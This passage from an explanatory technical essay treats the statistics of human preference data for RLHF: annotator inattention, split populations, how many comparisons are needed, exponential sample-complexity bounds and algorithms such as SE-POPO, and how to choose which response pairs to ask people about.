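In Xing's model, this happens when the real difference Δ is large but the attention multiplier β is low. The multiplier comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of examining the options. In the standard version, choice probabilities follow a sigmoid, and β is one divided by the cost of a unit of information. Xing uses the theory to motivate the model but does not fully derive the model from it.

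When attention (β) is low, the information each answer gives about Δ is proportional to β², so halving attention quadruples the number of answers needed to find the sign of Δ. Suppose one response is better by 4 but β is only 0.025. The gap, βΔ, is then 0.1, and a majority vote needs 1,080 answers. Raising β to 0.25 would reduce that to about ten.

Choice probabilities can't separate β from Δ, and the default, Xing's term for habits, adds to the ambiguity. For example, a gap of 0.1 could come from a default of 1.1, a β of 1 and a Δ of −1, in which case most people pick the worse option. Xing proves that any set of true values can fit any set of choice probabilities if the defaults are free to vary. If there are no defaults, the choice probabilities determine the sign of Δ for each pair where β is positive, but not its size.

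When a preference is near 50–50, a small bias can reverse the result. Suppose annotators favour the response on the left by 0.2, and the worse response, which trails by 0.1, always appears there. It will win 52.5% of the votes, and collecting more votes will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Randomizing the positions cancels this bias, but others may be harder to remove. For example, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during annotation systematically distort the labels.

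Uneven attention can also make a reward model reverse a pair even when the majority is right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the others, so the gaps estimated from their answers are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. In a model that gives each option one score, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. With equal numbers of answers for each pair, the best fit scores A at 0.27, B at 0.33 and C at 0. This ranks B above A, although most people prefer A when comparing the two directly. More answers of the same kind would not correct the error.

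Xing offers two pieces of evidence on how much attention varies. The first is an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter set the angles, so the true differences were known. A one-step difference produced a gap of 0.45 for the least sensitive participant, who would therefore pick the right bar 61% of the time, and 2.70 for the most sensitive, who would pick it 94% of the time. These figures reflect effort and eyesight as well as attention, and the task involved perception rather than preference.

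Attention to one option may also matter. When participants looked at one bar for a second longer than at the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, almost as large an increase as one step of real difference produced for an average participant. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were about to choose.

The second piece of evidence is a small excess of circular preferences in the Chatbot Arena votes, which uneven attention would produce. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair from 100 to 50 or 200, but it weakened from p = 0.008 to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The excess was largest for coding prompts, though it wasn't statistically significant there. Mathematical prompts showed no excess, which fits the attention explanation a little poorly because mathematical errors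 can be hard to spot too. Xing says the test doesn't establish the cause, since pooling the votes could also create circular preferences and the platform chose which models to pair.

If inattention is the problem, the obvious remedy is to help people see what they are missing. This is one aim of research on scalable oversight, which seeks to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Simple methods have had mixed results. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested several with evaluators who knew that a model was usually but not always correct, and found no overall advantage. But in one of their two studies, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

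### Divided populations

An even split can also come from two groups that disagree strongly. For example, half of a population might prefer the first option by a gap of 3 while the other half prefers the second by the same amount.

Asking the same people again distinguishes this population from an indifferent one. Someone with a gap of 3 in either direction will give the same answer twice 91% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent person. If an analyst asks 20 people twice, at least 15 will almost certainly repeat their answers in the divided population. The chance of that is 2% in the indifferent one.

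*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that single anonymous answers can't reveal how much of a split is lasting disagreement. It scores the two choices as +1 and −1 and defines lasting disagreement as the variance between people's average answers. This variance is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the example, those rates are 50% and 9%, so the variance is 0.82 out of a possible 1.

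Saravanan and colleagues also allow for people who have no preference but must choose anyway. An analyst can identify these people by letting them abstain. In simulations, a rule based on 512 single answers per question did little better than chance at deciding whether to average out the disagreement, personalize the responses or ask for more information. Adding both repeated questions and an option to abstain made the decisions reliable. The simulated data matched the theory's assumptions, including that a person's answers to a repeated question are independent. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make a population look more divided than it is.

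People quite often change their answers when they judge the same pair again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged 75 of them again three days later. They favoured the same response in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The rate for slight preferences was 59% (95% interval about 41% to 74%), so those preferences may have been close to random. The sample is small, and participants could also switch to "about the same", so a changed answer wasn't always a reversal.

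In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers don't reflect any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can change almost at random when they are asked again months later. Other people form a preference only when asked, and it depends on the wording or on whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks the same option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They want developers to separate weak preferences from arbitrary answers by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options.

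In one analysis of ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any annotators can flip a close majority, so some of these changes may have little to do with the quality of the answers.

To tell whether a person is indifferent or has missed something, the analyst has to change the conditions, for instance by giving the person more time or pointing out the relevant facts. Repeating the question isn't enough, because both indifference and oversight lead to inconsistent answers.

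| Cause of the even split | Same person asked twice | After a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equally good | Same answer half the time | Still even |
| Nobody notices a real difference | Same answer half the time | A majority emerges |
| Half the people are at +3 and half at −3 | Same answer 91% of the time | Probably still even |

### When a wrong call is cheap

If two options really are close, picking the worse one does little harm. A standard of 95% accuracy doesn't account for this, because an error at a gap of 0.1 counts as much as an error at a gap of 1.

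Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, instead judge a decision by its expected loss, the probability of choosing the worse option multiplied by the difference between the options. For the two opening lines, 100 answers give a 31% chance of error and an expected loss of 0.031. Asking 980 more people reduces the expected loss by 0.026, to 0.005, which is a small gain for that much work unless the choice affects a great many replies.

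With 100 answers, the expected loss is largest, at 0.034, when the gap is about 0.15. A larger gap makes mistakes less likely, and a smaller gap reduces the loss from each mistake. This maximum is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, so an analyst can choose n without knowing the gap. Manski and Tetenov prove a similar result for clinical trials. If patients' outcomes range from 0 to 1, a trial with 74 patients per treatment keeps the expected loss below 0.05, however the treatments compare.

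*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) applies this approach to a melanoma trial that compared removing patients' lymph nodes with monitoring them by ultrasound. The investigators enrolled 1,939 patients to have an 83% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in survival. They therefore accepted a 17% chance of missing that difference, which is an expected loss of 0.0085 (0.17 × 0.05). Keeping the expected loss to that level takes only 488 patients, 244 per treatment, even after allowing for the side effects of surgery.

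This argument applies to preference data only if the gap measures how much is lost by choosing the worse response. If one response is better by 4 but inattention reduces the measured gap to 0.1, a 31% chance of choosing the worse one gives an average loss of 1.2, 40 times the loss calculated from the gap. In a divided population, either choice gives half the people an option that is worse for them by 3. Offering each group its preferred option avoids this loss, which collecting more answers about the average preference can't do.

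Small losses also add up when a developer makes many such decisions. Suppose there are 40 possible changes to a chatbot whose effects add together, and 20 would improve it by 0.1 each while the other 20 would make it worse by 0.1 each. With 100 answers per change, a developer who follows the majority vote accepts about 14 good changes and 6 bad ones, for a total improvement of about 0.8. With 1,080 answers per change, the developer accepts 19 good changes and 1 bad one, for an improvement of 1.8. People would prefer the new chatbot to the original 68% of the time in the first case and 86% in the second, but the better result requires 43,200 answers instead of 4,000.

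Training can accumulate small errors in a similar way. Suppose each extra sentence makes a response worse by 0.05, but the reward model scores it as an improvement of 0.05. The mistake is trivial when two responses differ by one sentence. But if training on those scores makes responses 20 sentences longer, the total loss is 1, and people would prefer the original length 73% of the time.

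## Budgeting comparisons for a whole utility function

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so a developer needs a whole utility function. Measuring every pair separately would require too many answers. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs. If every pair is even, a standard error of 0.25 requires 64 answers per pair, or about 32 million in total. But a utility function gives each response one score that applies in every comparison, so an answer about one pair also gives information about others.

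### The information matrix

The simplest kind of utility function is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe an option. The utility gap between two options depends only on the differences between their features, so a feature with the same value for both has no effect on the gap. For a language model, the features can be the network's internal summary of a prompt and response, and the weights are those of the reward model's final layer. Liu and colleagues report that this summary contains 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

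With one unknown gap, an answer carries information p(1 − p). With several unknown weights, the information takes the form of a matrix. If x is the list of feature differences for a pair, each comparison of that pair adds

p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

to the total. The term x xᵀ, called the outer product, is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th feature difference times the j-th. Inverting the total gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights and shows how their errors move together.

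Suppose a developer rates responses for accuracy and brevity, and people's true weights are 2 per point of accuracy and 1 per point of brevity. The table shows what one answer adds to the matrix for three kinds of pairs.

| Difference in accuracy, brevity | Gap | p(1 − p) | Accuracy entry | Brevity entry | Cross entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 0 | 0.197 | 0 |
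| 1, −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |

A hundred answers about accuracy alone and a hundred about brevity alone give standard errors of 0.31 and 0.23 for the two weights.

In the last row, one response is a point more accurate but two points less brief, and people split evenly. Even a million answers to such pairs couldn't determine the weights, because the resulting matrix has no inverse. The answers show only that a point of accuracy is worth two points of brevity, which is true of weights of 2 and 1 but also of 20 and 10. Combining 100 of these answers with 100 about accuracy alone makes it possible to estimate both weights. The standard error of the brevity weight is then 0.18, smaller than the 0.23 from asking about brevity directly.

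Answers about pairs with small gaps can also help estimate larger gaps. Two responses that differ by three points of accuracy have a gap of 6, and measuring it directly to within a standard error of 0.25 takes about 6,490 answers. The developer could instead ask about pairs that differ by one point and multiply the estimated weight by three. This also triples the error, so the weight needs a standard error of 0.083, but that takes only 1,370 answers.

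The matrix is the same whether 100 answers come from one pair or from 100 different pairs with the same feature differences, so one answer per pair can be enough. The total number of answers needed depends mainly on the number of weights. With d weights and n answers, multiplying the variance of each fitted gap by its pair's p(1 − p) and summing across the dataset gives d. When all the pairs are nearly even, the average variance is therefore 4d/n, and a typical standard error of 0.25 requires 64 answers per weight, or about 262,000 answers for 4,096 weights. The effective number of weights may be much smaller, because many features rise and fall together and regularization keeps poorly supported weights near zero.

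All of this assumes that the model is right. Suppose the first point of accuracy adds 2 to a response's utility but each further point adds only 1. A three-point difference is worth 4, but a developer who extrapolates from the first point would report 6, with a misleadingly small standard error. The calculation also treats the features as fixed, but developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights.

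### Which items people compare

Some items have no useful features, only a score each. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) derives minimax bounds on the error in estimating such scores when the analyst fixes the list of comparisons in advance. These bounds describe the worst-case error of the best possible method.

With d items and n answers, the squared error of the estimated utility gaps, averaged over the pairs that people compared, is proportional to d/n. This holds for any choice of pairs, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. For pairs that nobody compared, the error depends heavily on which pairs the analyst chose. The next table shows results calculated from the information matrix for 11 items of nearly equal utility and 1,000 answers.

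| Design | Answers per compared pair | Standard error for a compared pair | Largest standard error for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item against every other | 18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Every item against one reference item | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Each item against the next in a chain | 100 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The two ends of the chain are ten steps apart, and the errors of all ten steps add up. With a reference item, any two items are at most two steps apart.

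Shah and colleagues prove that the first two designs are the best possible up to a constant factor. Under either design, twice as many items require twice as many answers for the same precision per item. A chain requires at least four times as many answers, as does a "barbell", where people compare items freely within two groups but compare only one pair across them. A developer would create a barbell by merging two separately collected datasets through a single shared comparison.

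Comparing every pair is rarely practical, since 100 items form 4,950 pairs. An expander, a sparse network in which no group of items is poorly connected to the rest, achieves the same rate with far fewer distinct pairs. If each of the 100 items has four partners, there are 200 pairs. In simulations, the error was lowest when every pair was available or every item was compared with a common reference, and highest for the chain and the barbell.

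Uneven coverage can also mislead a developer who only wants the best option. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend Shah's results to options with features. They construct a case with four options where picking the one with the highest maximum-likelihood score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. An option with little data can get a high score by luck, so they subtract a margin for uncertainty from each score before choosing, a method called pessimism. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

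### The constant that grows exponentially

These guarantees all assume a limit on how far apart the scores can be. Shah and colleagues prove that without one, the worst-case error is infinite. Even with a limit, their upper and lower bounds match only in how they depend on the number of items and answers. If the limit is 6, the factors that depend on it differ between the two bounds by more than four million.

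Zhu and colleagues make the dependence explicit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the gaps, averaged over the compared pairs, is at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n),

where γ is p(1 − p) at the largest gap the model allows. Call that gap R. (Their lemma for pairs uses R/2, the largest single score, but a later theorem that covers the same case uses R.) For large R, γ is close to e^(−R), so the number of answers that guarantees a given precision grows as e^(2R). The factor 1/γ² is 91 at R = 2, 164,000 at R = 6 and 485 million at R = 10.

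Measuring a single wide gap takes only on the order of e^R comparisons, so this guarantee calls for more comparisons than would be needed if every question were about the most lopsided pair. Bounds of this kind treat the sigmoid as if it were as flat for every pair as it is at a gap of R. They also assume a fixed amount of noise in each answer, although answers to lopsided pairs vary very little. Accounting for that lower noise would cancel one of the two factors of γ.

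Some papers avoid the constant by limiting the rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and uses the model's scores without Zhu's deduction or any bonus for uncertainty. The number of comparisons it needs to get within ε of the best policy grows only as 1/ε. The bound contains no term for the range of the rewards because the paper assumes that they lie between 0 and 1.

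In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes the rewards and can rescale them to between 0 and 1 without losing anything. With preference data, rescaling the rewards changes the predicted choices, because the sigmoid converts reward gaps into choice probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so people choose the higher-reward response at most about 73% of the time, which rules out near-certain choices.

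Wu and colleagues use the assumption when they convert errors in choice probabilities into errors in gaps. Over the permitted range, the slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/(2e), or 0.18, so they multiply the squared error by 2e, about 5.4. (This factor should be squared too, making it about 30, but it is still a fixed number.) If gaps could reach 6, the corresponding factor would be the 164,000 from Zhu's bound. Wu and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but a reader who sees only the theorem could easily conclude that strong preferences need no extra comparisons.

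### How SE-POPO avoids the exponential cost

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced XPO, which it describes as the first practical and provably efficient algorithm for exploring new responses in online RLHF with general models. XPO adds a bonus to the DPO objective that encourages the language model to try responses whose rewards are uncertain. Its proven bound still grows exponentially with R, and according to Chen and colleagues, the paper conjectured that this might be unavoidable.

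The exponential term appears because the proofs first bound the error in choice probabilities and then convert it into an error in rewards:

error in reward ≈ error in probability / slope of the sigmoid.

At a reward gap of 10, the slope of the choice probability is 0.000045, so an error of 0.0001 in the probability corresponds to an error of about 2 in the reward.

Chen and colleagues argue that this weakness is in the algorithms as well as the proofs. Several methods compare the current model's response with one from the initial model. Suppose the initial model's response has a utility of 0, the current model's has 5 and the best possible response has 10. The current response wins 99.3% of comparisons with the initial one, and the best response would win 99.995%. The difference is less than one percentage point, so the comparisons barely indicate that a much better response exists.

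If the comparison response has a utility of 4 instead, the current response wins 73% of the time and the best one wins 99.8% of the time. The same difference in utility now changes the choice probability by 27 percentage points.

Chen's algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore switches to an improved comparison model after each round. Within a round, it replaces XPO's bonus for responses that might have a high reward with a bonus for responses that might have a high probability of beating the comparison response.

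Even if the best response beats a poor comparison model almost every time, the algorithm can find a response that beats it well over half the time, which improves the reward by a fixed amount. About R rounds are enough to close the gap to the best response. Once the current response's reward exceeds the comparison response's by no more than 1, the current response's shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in choice probability, so the exponential factor disappears.

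The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best policy then grows as R⁷/ε², apart from logarithmic terms and a factor for the number of features. This disproves the conjecture, but ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21, and larger than e^(2R) until R reaches about 6.6. The theorem is therefore more useful for very wide ranges than for moderate ones. Its underlying idea is to measure an algorithm's losses in choice probabilities instead of rewards, which *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a line of work that followed the earlier bounds.

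Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model standing in for human annotators. On new prompts of the same kind, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons, XPO 73.0% and repeated DPO 72.4%. The differences were larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark, with length-corrected scores of 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1. These gains are modest and don't suggest that the older methods needed exponentially many comparisons on this data.

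A second experiment tests the explanation more directly. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of repeated DPO. One drew both responses from the current model, and the other drew one from the current model and one from the initial model. After three rounds, the two versions beat the initial model at similar rates, 91.2% and 89.4%. But between the second and third rounds, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 when both responses came from the current model, and only from −4.09 to −2.63 when one came from the initial model. (The paper's table swaps the two final averages, but its text and main results support this reading.) Comparing against the weak initial model slowed the improvement, but the slowdown barely showed in the win rates against that model.

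### When the exponential cost is real

A worst-case bound covers datasets in which every choice is as close to certain as the model allows. Most datasets also contain pairs where the choice is near-even, and these provide most of the information.

Suppose the gaps in a dataset follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. A mean of zero is reasonable if both responses come from the same model, since neither is favored in advance. When s is large, the average information in an answer is about 0.4/s, which is the distribution's density at zero. Doubling all the gaps roughly halves the share of pairs close enough to be informative, and therefore the average information.

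| Standard deviation of the gaps, s | Average information in one answer | Information from a pair with a gap of 2s | Information about s in one answer | Standard error of s after 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.105 | 0.144 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.018 | 0.061 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.000045 | 0.0083 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.000000002 | 0.0012 | 0.90 |

At s = 5, the average answer carries 0.075 units of information, less than a third of the maximum but more than 1,600 times as much as an answer about a pair with a gap of 10. The 31% of pairs with gaps between −2 and 2 provide 79% of the total information.

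The last two columns are for an analyst who knows the relative sizes of all the gaps but not their overall scale. Close pairs hardly help, because doubling a gap of almost zero leaves it almost zero. The useful pairs have moderate gaps, roughly between 1 and 4. As s grows, their share of the dataset falls in proportion to 1/s. A given change in s also moves these gaps less, which reduces the information from each pair in proportion to 1/s². The information about the scale therefore falls roughly as 1/s³, much faster than the average information but much more slowly than exponential decay.

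The scale is easy to estimate in percentage terms, with a standard error between 6% and 9% of s in every row after 1,000 answers. Larger gaps improve the estimate of the features' relative importance. With two independent features, 1,000 answers determine the direction of the weights to within about 4 degrees at s = 1 and about 1 degree at s = 10.

In *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, Hsu and Mazumdar (2023) study this kind of data with normally distributed features. They prove that the number of answers needed follows different rules at low, moderate and high levels of noise, so a single exponential constant doesn't describe such data well.

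When nearly all the pairs are lopsided, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the typical utility gap. Suppose a developer always compares a strong model with a weak one, and the gaps have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The average information per comparison is then 0.00055. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8, it would be 0.049, nearly 90 times as much.

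A dataset can also look informative overall but provide little information about one feature. Suppose a question has one correct answer, and being correct adds 8 to a response's utility. Half of the pairs contain two correct or two incorrect responses, and people split almost evenly on them. These pairs provide plenty of information about style but none about the value of being correct. That information has to come from the other half, where the gap is about 8, so estimating the value of correctness to within 0.25 takes about 95,000 answers in total. If the question allows partly correct responses, including them would create pairs with smaller gaps. Otherwise, the developer needs pairs in which the incorrect response has other advantages that nearly make up for the error, and there may be no advantages that large.

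### When the curve has the wrong shape

Comparisons between close pairs can help measure wide gaps only if the sigmoid describes choices in both cases. An analyst who fits the wrong curve can rank the items correctly but get the distances between them wrong.

For example, if people's choices follow Thurstone's normal curve, an analyst who applies the sigmoid reads a gap of one standard deviation as 1.67 in log-odds and a gap of three standard deviations as 6.61, almost four times as large.

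The result also depends on which pairs people compare. Take four items, A to D, spaced one standard deviation apart. If people compare only neighbouring items, the sigmoid estimate of the gap between A and D is 5.0 (three steps of 1.67). If they compare A with D directly, the estimate is 6.6. More answers make both estimates more precise but don't bring them closer together. The first estimate implies that people will choose D over A about once in 150 comparisons, but they actually do so about once in 740.

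Some conclusions hold even if the assumed curve relating utility gaps to choice probabilities is wrong. If people prefer A to B exactly as often as they prefer B to C, then B's utility is halfway between A's and C's under any curve that always rises as the gap grows.

Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, proposes learning the curve from the data. The method first fits scores with an ordinary sigmoid. It then keeps the scores fixed and replaces the sigmoid with the best-fitting curve that never falls as the gap grows and treats both items symmetrically. It refits the scores with the new curve and keeps alternating between these two steps.

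To fit the curve, the method sorts the pairs by estimated gap. Wherever the observed win rate falls as the gap grows, the method merges the pairs involved and gives them their average win rate. For example, if pairs with estimated gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have win rates of 60%, 70% and 66%, the curve passes through 60% and then stays flat at 68% for the other two.

The fit to the training data never gets worse from one step to the next, but the method may not find the best scores. Flat stretches also create ties, in which two items can have different scores but a predicted choice probability of 50%. Yamasaki considers this appropriate when there is too little data to rank them. Because of these ties, Yamasaki ranks items by their average predicted win rate against all the others instead of by their scores. In tests on simulated data and on results from Premier League football, Major League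 Baseball and men's professional tennis, the method could improve both predictions and rankings.

It is less suited to measuring strong preferences. If all the answers agree for the pairs with the widest utility gaps, the fitted curve is flat at 100% there, and the data no longer distinguish a wide gap from a wider one. The sigmoid distinguishes them only because the analyst has assumed its shape. A predicted probability of exactly 100% also gives an infinite logistic loss if someone later makes the opposite choice.

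The choice of comparisons matters even more when the model does not assume a curve. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) considers models that assume only a consistent order, in which a better item does at least as well as a worse one against any opponent. Under these models, some designs leave a substantial error even after infinitely many answers, although they connect all the items, which would be enough with a fixed curve. This happens in particular when people never compare the items in a large group with each other.

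One such design compares every item with a single reference item, and it is among the best designs under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to the reference 80% of the time and C to the reference 60% of the time. The model subtracts the log-odds and predicts that people will prefer A to C 73% of the time. Without the model, the order of the three items allows anything from 50% to 80%, and only direct comparisons of A and C can narrow that range.

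## Choosing which pairs to ask about

Generating extra responses with a language model costs less than having people compare them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore suggest generating many responses to each prompt and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs, and which of these are most informative depends on what the developer wants to learn.

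### The best gap for each aim

An answer is most informative for measuring a single gap in absolute terms when people split evenly between the two options. Evenly split pairs are much less useful for other purposes.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much people value accuracy. If two responses differ only in accuracy, by x points, the gap in value between them is x times the weight of a point. One answer carries x²p(1 − p) units of information about that weight, where p is the probability that a person picks the more accurate response. The analyst learns nothing when x is zero, because people split evenly however much they value accuracy, and almost nothing when x is very large, because nearly everyone picks the more accurate response. The information is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people pick the more accurate response. If a point of accuracy is worth 2, the best pairs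 differ by 1.2 points.

At that gap, estimating the weight with a standard error of 10% takes 228 answers. The same precision takes about 1,700 answers at a gap of 0.5 and 1,130 at a gap of 6.

If people also favour whichever response they see first, the analyst may want to estimate this position bias together with the weight. The log-odds are then the bias plus the weight times x. The classical solution (Atkinson and Woods, 2015, *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*) is to ask half the questions at log-odds of +1.54 and half at −1.54, where the choice probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. If the bias is small, the analyst can show a single pair, with a gap of 1.54, in both orders.

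| Gap | Choice probability | Information about the gap | Information about the scale | Both scale and position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.145 | 0.345 | 0.224 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.283 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.015 |

The third column is p(1 − p), the information about the bias. The fourth is the gap squared times p(1 − p), which measures precision relative to the size of the weight. The last column is the geometric mean of the two. A gap of 1.54 provides 58% of the maximum information about the bias and 79% of the maximum about the scale.

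With several features, the best pairs can be more or less lopsided than this. Atkinson and Woods recommend, as a general guide, questions with choice probabilities between 0.15 and 0.85.

### Stepping stones

To measure a wide gap, an analyst can add items that lie between the two options, compare neighbouring items, and sum the estimated gaps. The table shows the total number of answers needed to measure a gap of 6 with a standard error of 0.25. The last column assumes that 2% of answers are coin flips and that the analyst knows this.

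| Evenly spaced items in between | Gap at each step | Answers needed | With 2% careless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6,490 | 34,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,420 | 1,740 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,370 | 1,510 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1,720 | 1,840 |
| 5 | 1 | 2,930 | 3,080 |

Using a single midpoint item reduces the number of answers needed by more than three quarters. The reduction is even larger when some answers are careless, because genuine reversals at a gap of 3 are common enough to be distinguished from careless ones.

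Adding too many items wastes answers. With k steps and n answers in total, each step gets n/k answers, so its variance is k / (n p(1 − p)). The k variances add up to k² / (n p(1 − p)). Since k is the whole gap divided by the step, the number of answers needed is

n = (whole gap)² / (s² × step² × p(1 − p)),

where s is the standard error. The term step² × p(1 − p) is the information about the scale from the previous table, so the ideal step is again 2.4. The cost now grows with the square of the gap instead of exponentially. Measuring a gap of 12 directly would take 2.6 million answers, but five steps of 2.4 need only about 5,250.

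The items don't have to be evenly spaced. If the only available item divides the gap of 6 into steps of 2 and 4, the analyst needs about 1,800 answers, with 2.4 times as many on the wider step as on the narrower one.

A chain of neighbours was the worst design for the 11 nearly equal items in the previous section, but it becomes the best one when items are far apart. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, prove when this happens. For every pair of items that aren't neighbours, the variance from one direct answer must be at least the sum of the variances from one answer about each step between them. Comparing only neighbours then gives the smallest joint uncertainty about all the utilities. For evenly spaced items, the condition holds once the steps reach 1.06. In an example with four items, as the gaps grow, dividing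 the answers equally among all six pairs eventually takes twice as many answers as the chain for the same precision.

### Fitting, asking and refitting

To choose pairs with a gap of 2.4, the analyst has to know roughly how large the gaps are, which is what the questions are meant to find out. Atkinson and Woods describe the usual way round this:

1. Start with a guess or a small pilot, and fit the model.
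2. Treat the fitted utilities as true and compute the best questions.
3. Ask a few of them and refit the model.
4. Repeat until the estimates are precise enough or the budget runs out.

A bad starting guess can greatly increase the number of answers needed. In one example, the analyst designs the questions for a weight of 0.5 when the true weight is 2. The pairs then have gaps of about 6 instead of 1.54, and the design is only 5.7% efficient, so it needs 17 times as many answers as the best one. Designing for a weight of 2 when the true weight is 0.5 is less harmful, leaving the design 42% efficient. An analyst who is unsure should therefore begin with pairs that are probably too close. Another option is to average the criterion over a range of plausible weights, which usually spreads the questions over more kinds of pairs.

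### D-optimal design

With many weights, the analyst needs a single number to summarise the information matrix, and D-optimal design uses the determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller region of weights consistent with the answers.

Let V be the current variance of a pair's estimated gap. One more answer about that pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) × V.

The best next question is therefore the one with the largest p(1 − p) × V. The variance V measures how unsure the analyst is about the gap, and p(1 − p) measures how precisely an answer would reveal it.

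In the previous section's example, a point of accuracy was worth 2 and a point of brevity 1. Suppose the analyst has already collected 100 answers about accuracy alone and 100 about brevity alone.

| Difference in accuracy, brevity | Gap | p(1 − p) | V | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| 1, −2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.075 |
| 3, 0 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.857 | 0.002 |

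The next question should be about the third pair, in which one response is more accurate and the other is briefer. A rule based only on V would select the last pair, where almost everyone gives the same answer.

Some designs leave out p(1 − p) and consider only the features. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that these designs are not guaranteed to be optimal. They are nearly optimal when all the gaps are small, because p(1 − p) is then nearly the same for every pair.

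### Why the most uncertain answer can be a poor choice

A simpler rule, called uncertainty sampling or entropy sampling, picks the pair whose predicted choice probability is closest to 0.5. In the example above, it would also choose the third pair. But after about 130 answers to such questions, D-optimal design would return to asking about accuracy alone, while uncertainty sampling would continue with the even pairs. Under uncertainty sampling, the standard error of the accuracy weight would stay above 0.25 however many answers came in, because answers to even pairs give no information about the scale of the weights. In practice the fitted weights are slightly wrong, so some of the chosen pairs are not quite even and provide a little information about the scale.

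Uncertainty sampling also treats two kinds of uncertainty alike. A model can predict a 50% split because it assigns high probability to a gap close to zero, or because it assigns equal probability to gaps of +4 and −4. An answer gives almost no information about the sign of the gap in the first case but nearly settles it in the second. If a dataset contains many close pairs, uncertainty sampling can use most of its queries on pairs whose answers are nearly random.

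Expected information gain avoids this mistake. It is the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters, which *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes as a criterion for choosing questions. It equals the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the utilities were known. This difference is the part of the uncertainty that an answer can reduce. Saturated pairs also score low. If a gap is equally likely to be 4 or 6, the expected gain is only 0.005 bits.

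This criterion requires a probability distribution over the model's parameters, which is hard to compute for a large network. *Reviving The Classics* explains that if the distribution is approximately normal, maximising the information gain reduces to D-optimal design.

### When only the order matters

A developer may only need to know which response in each pair is better. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that D-optimal design is the wrong target in that case, because it keeps reducing uncertainty about pairs whose order is already clear.

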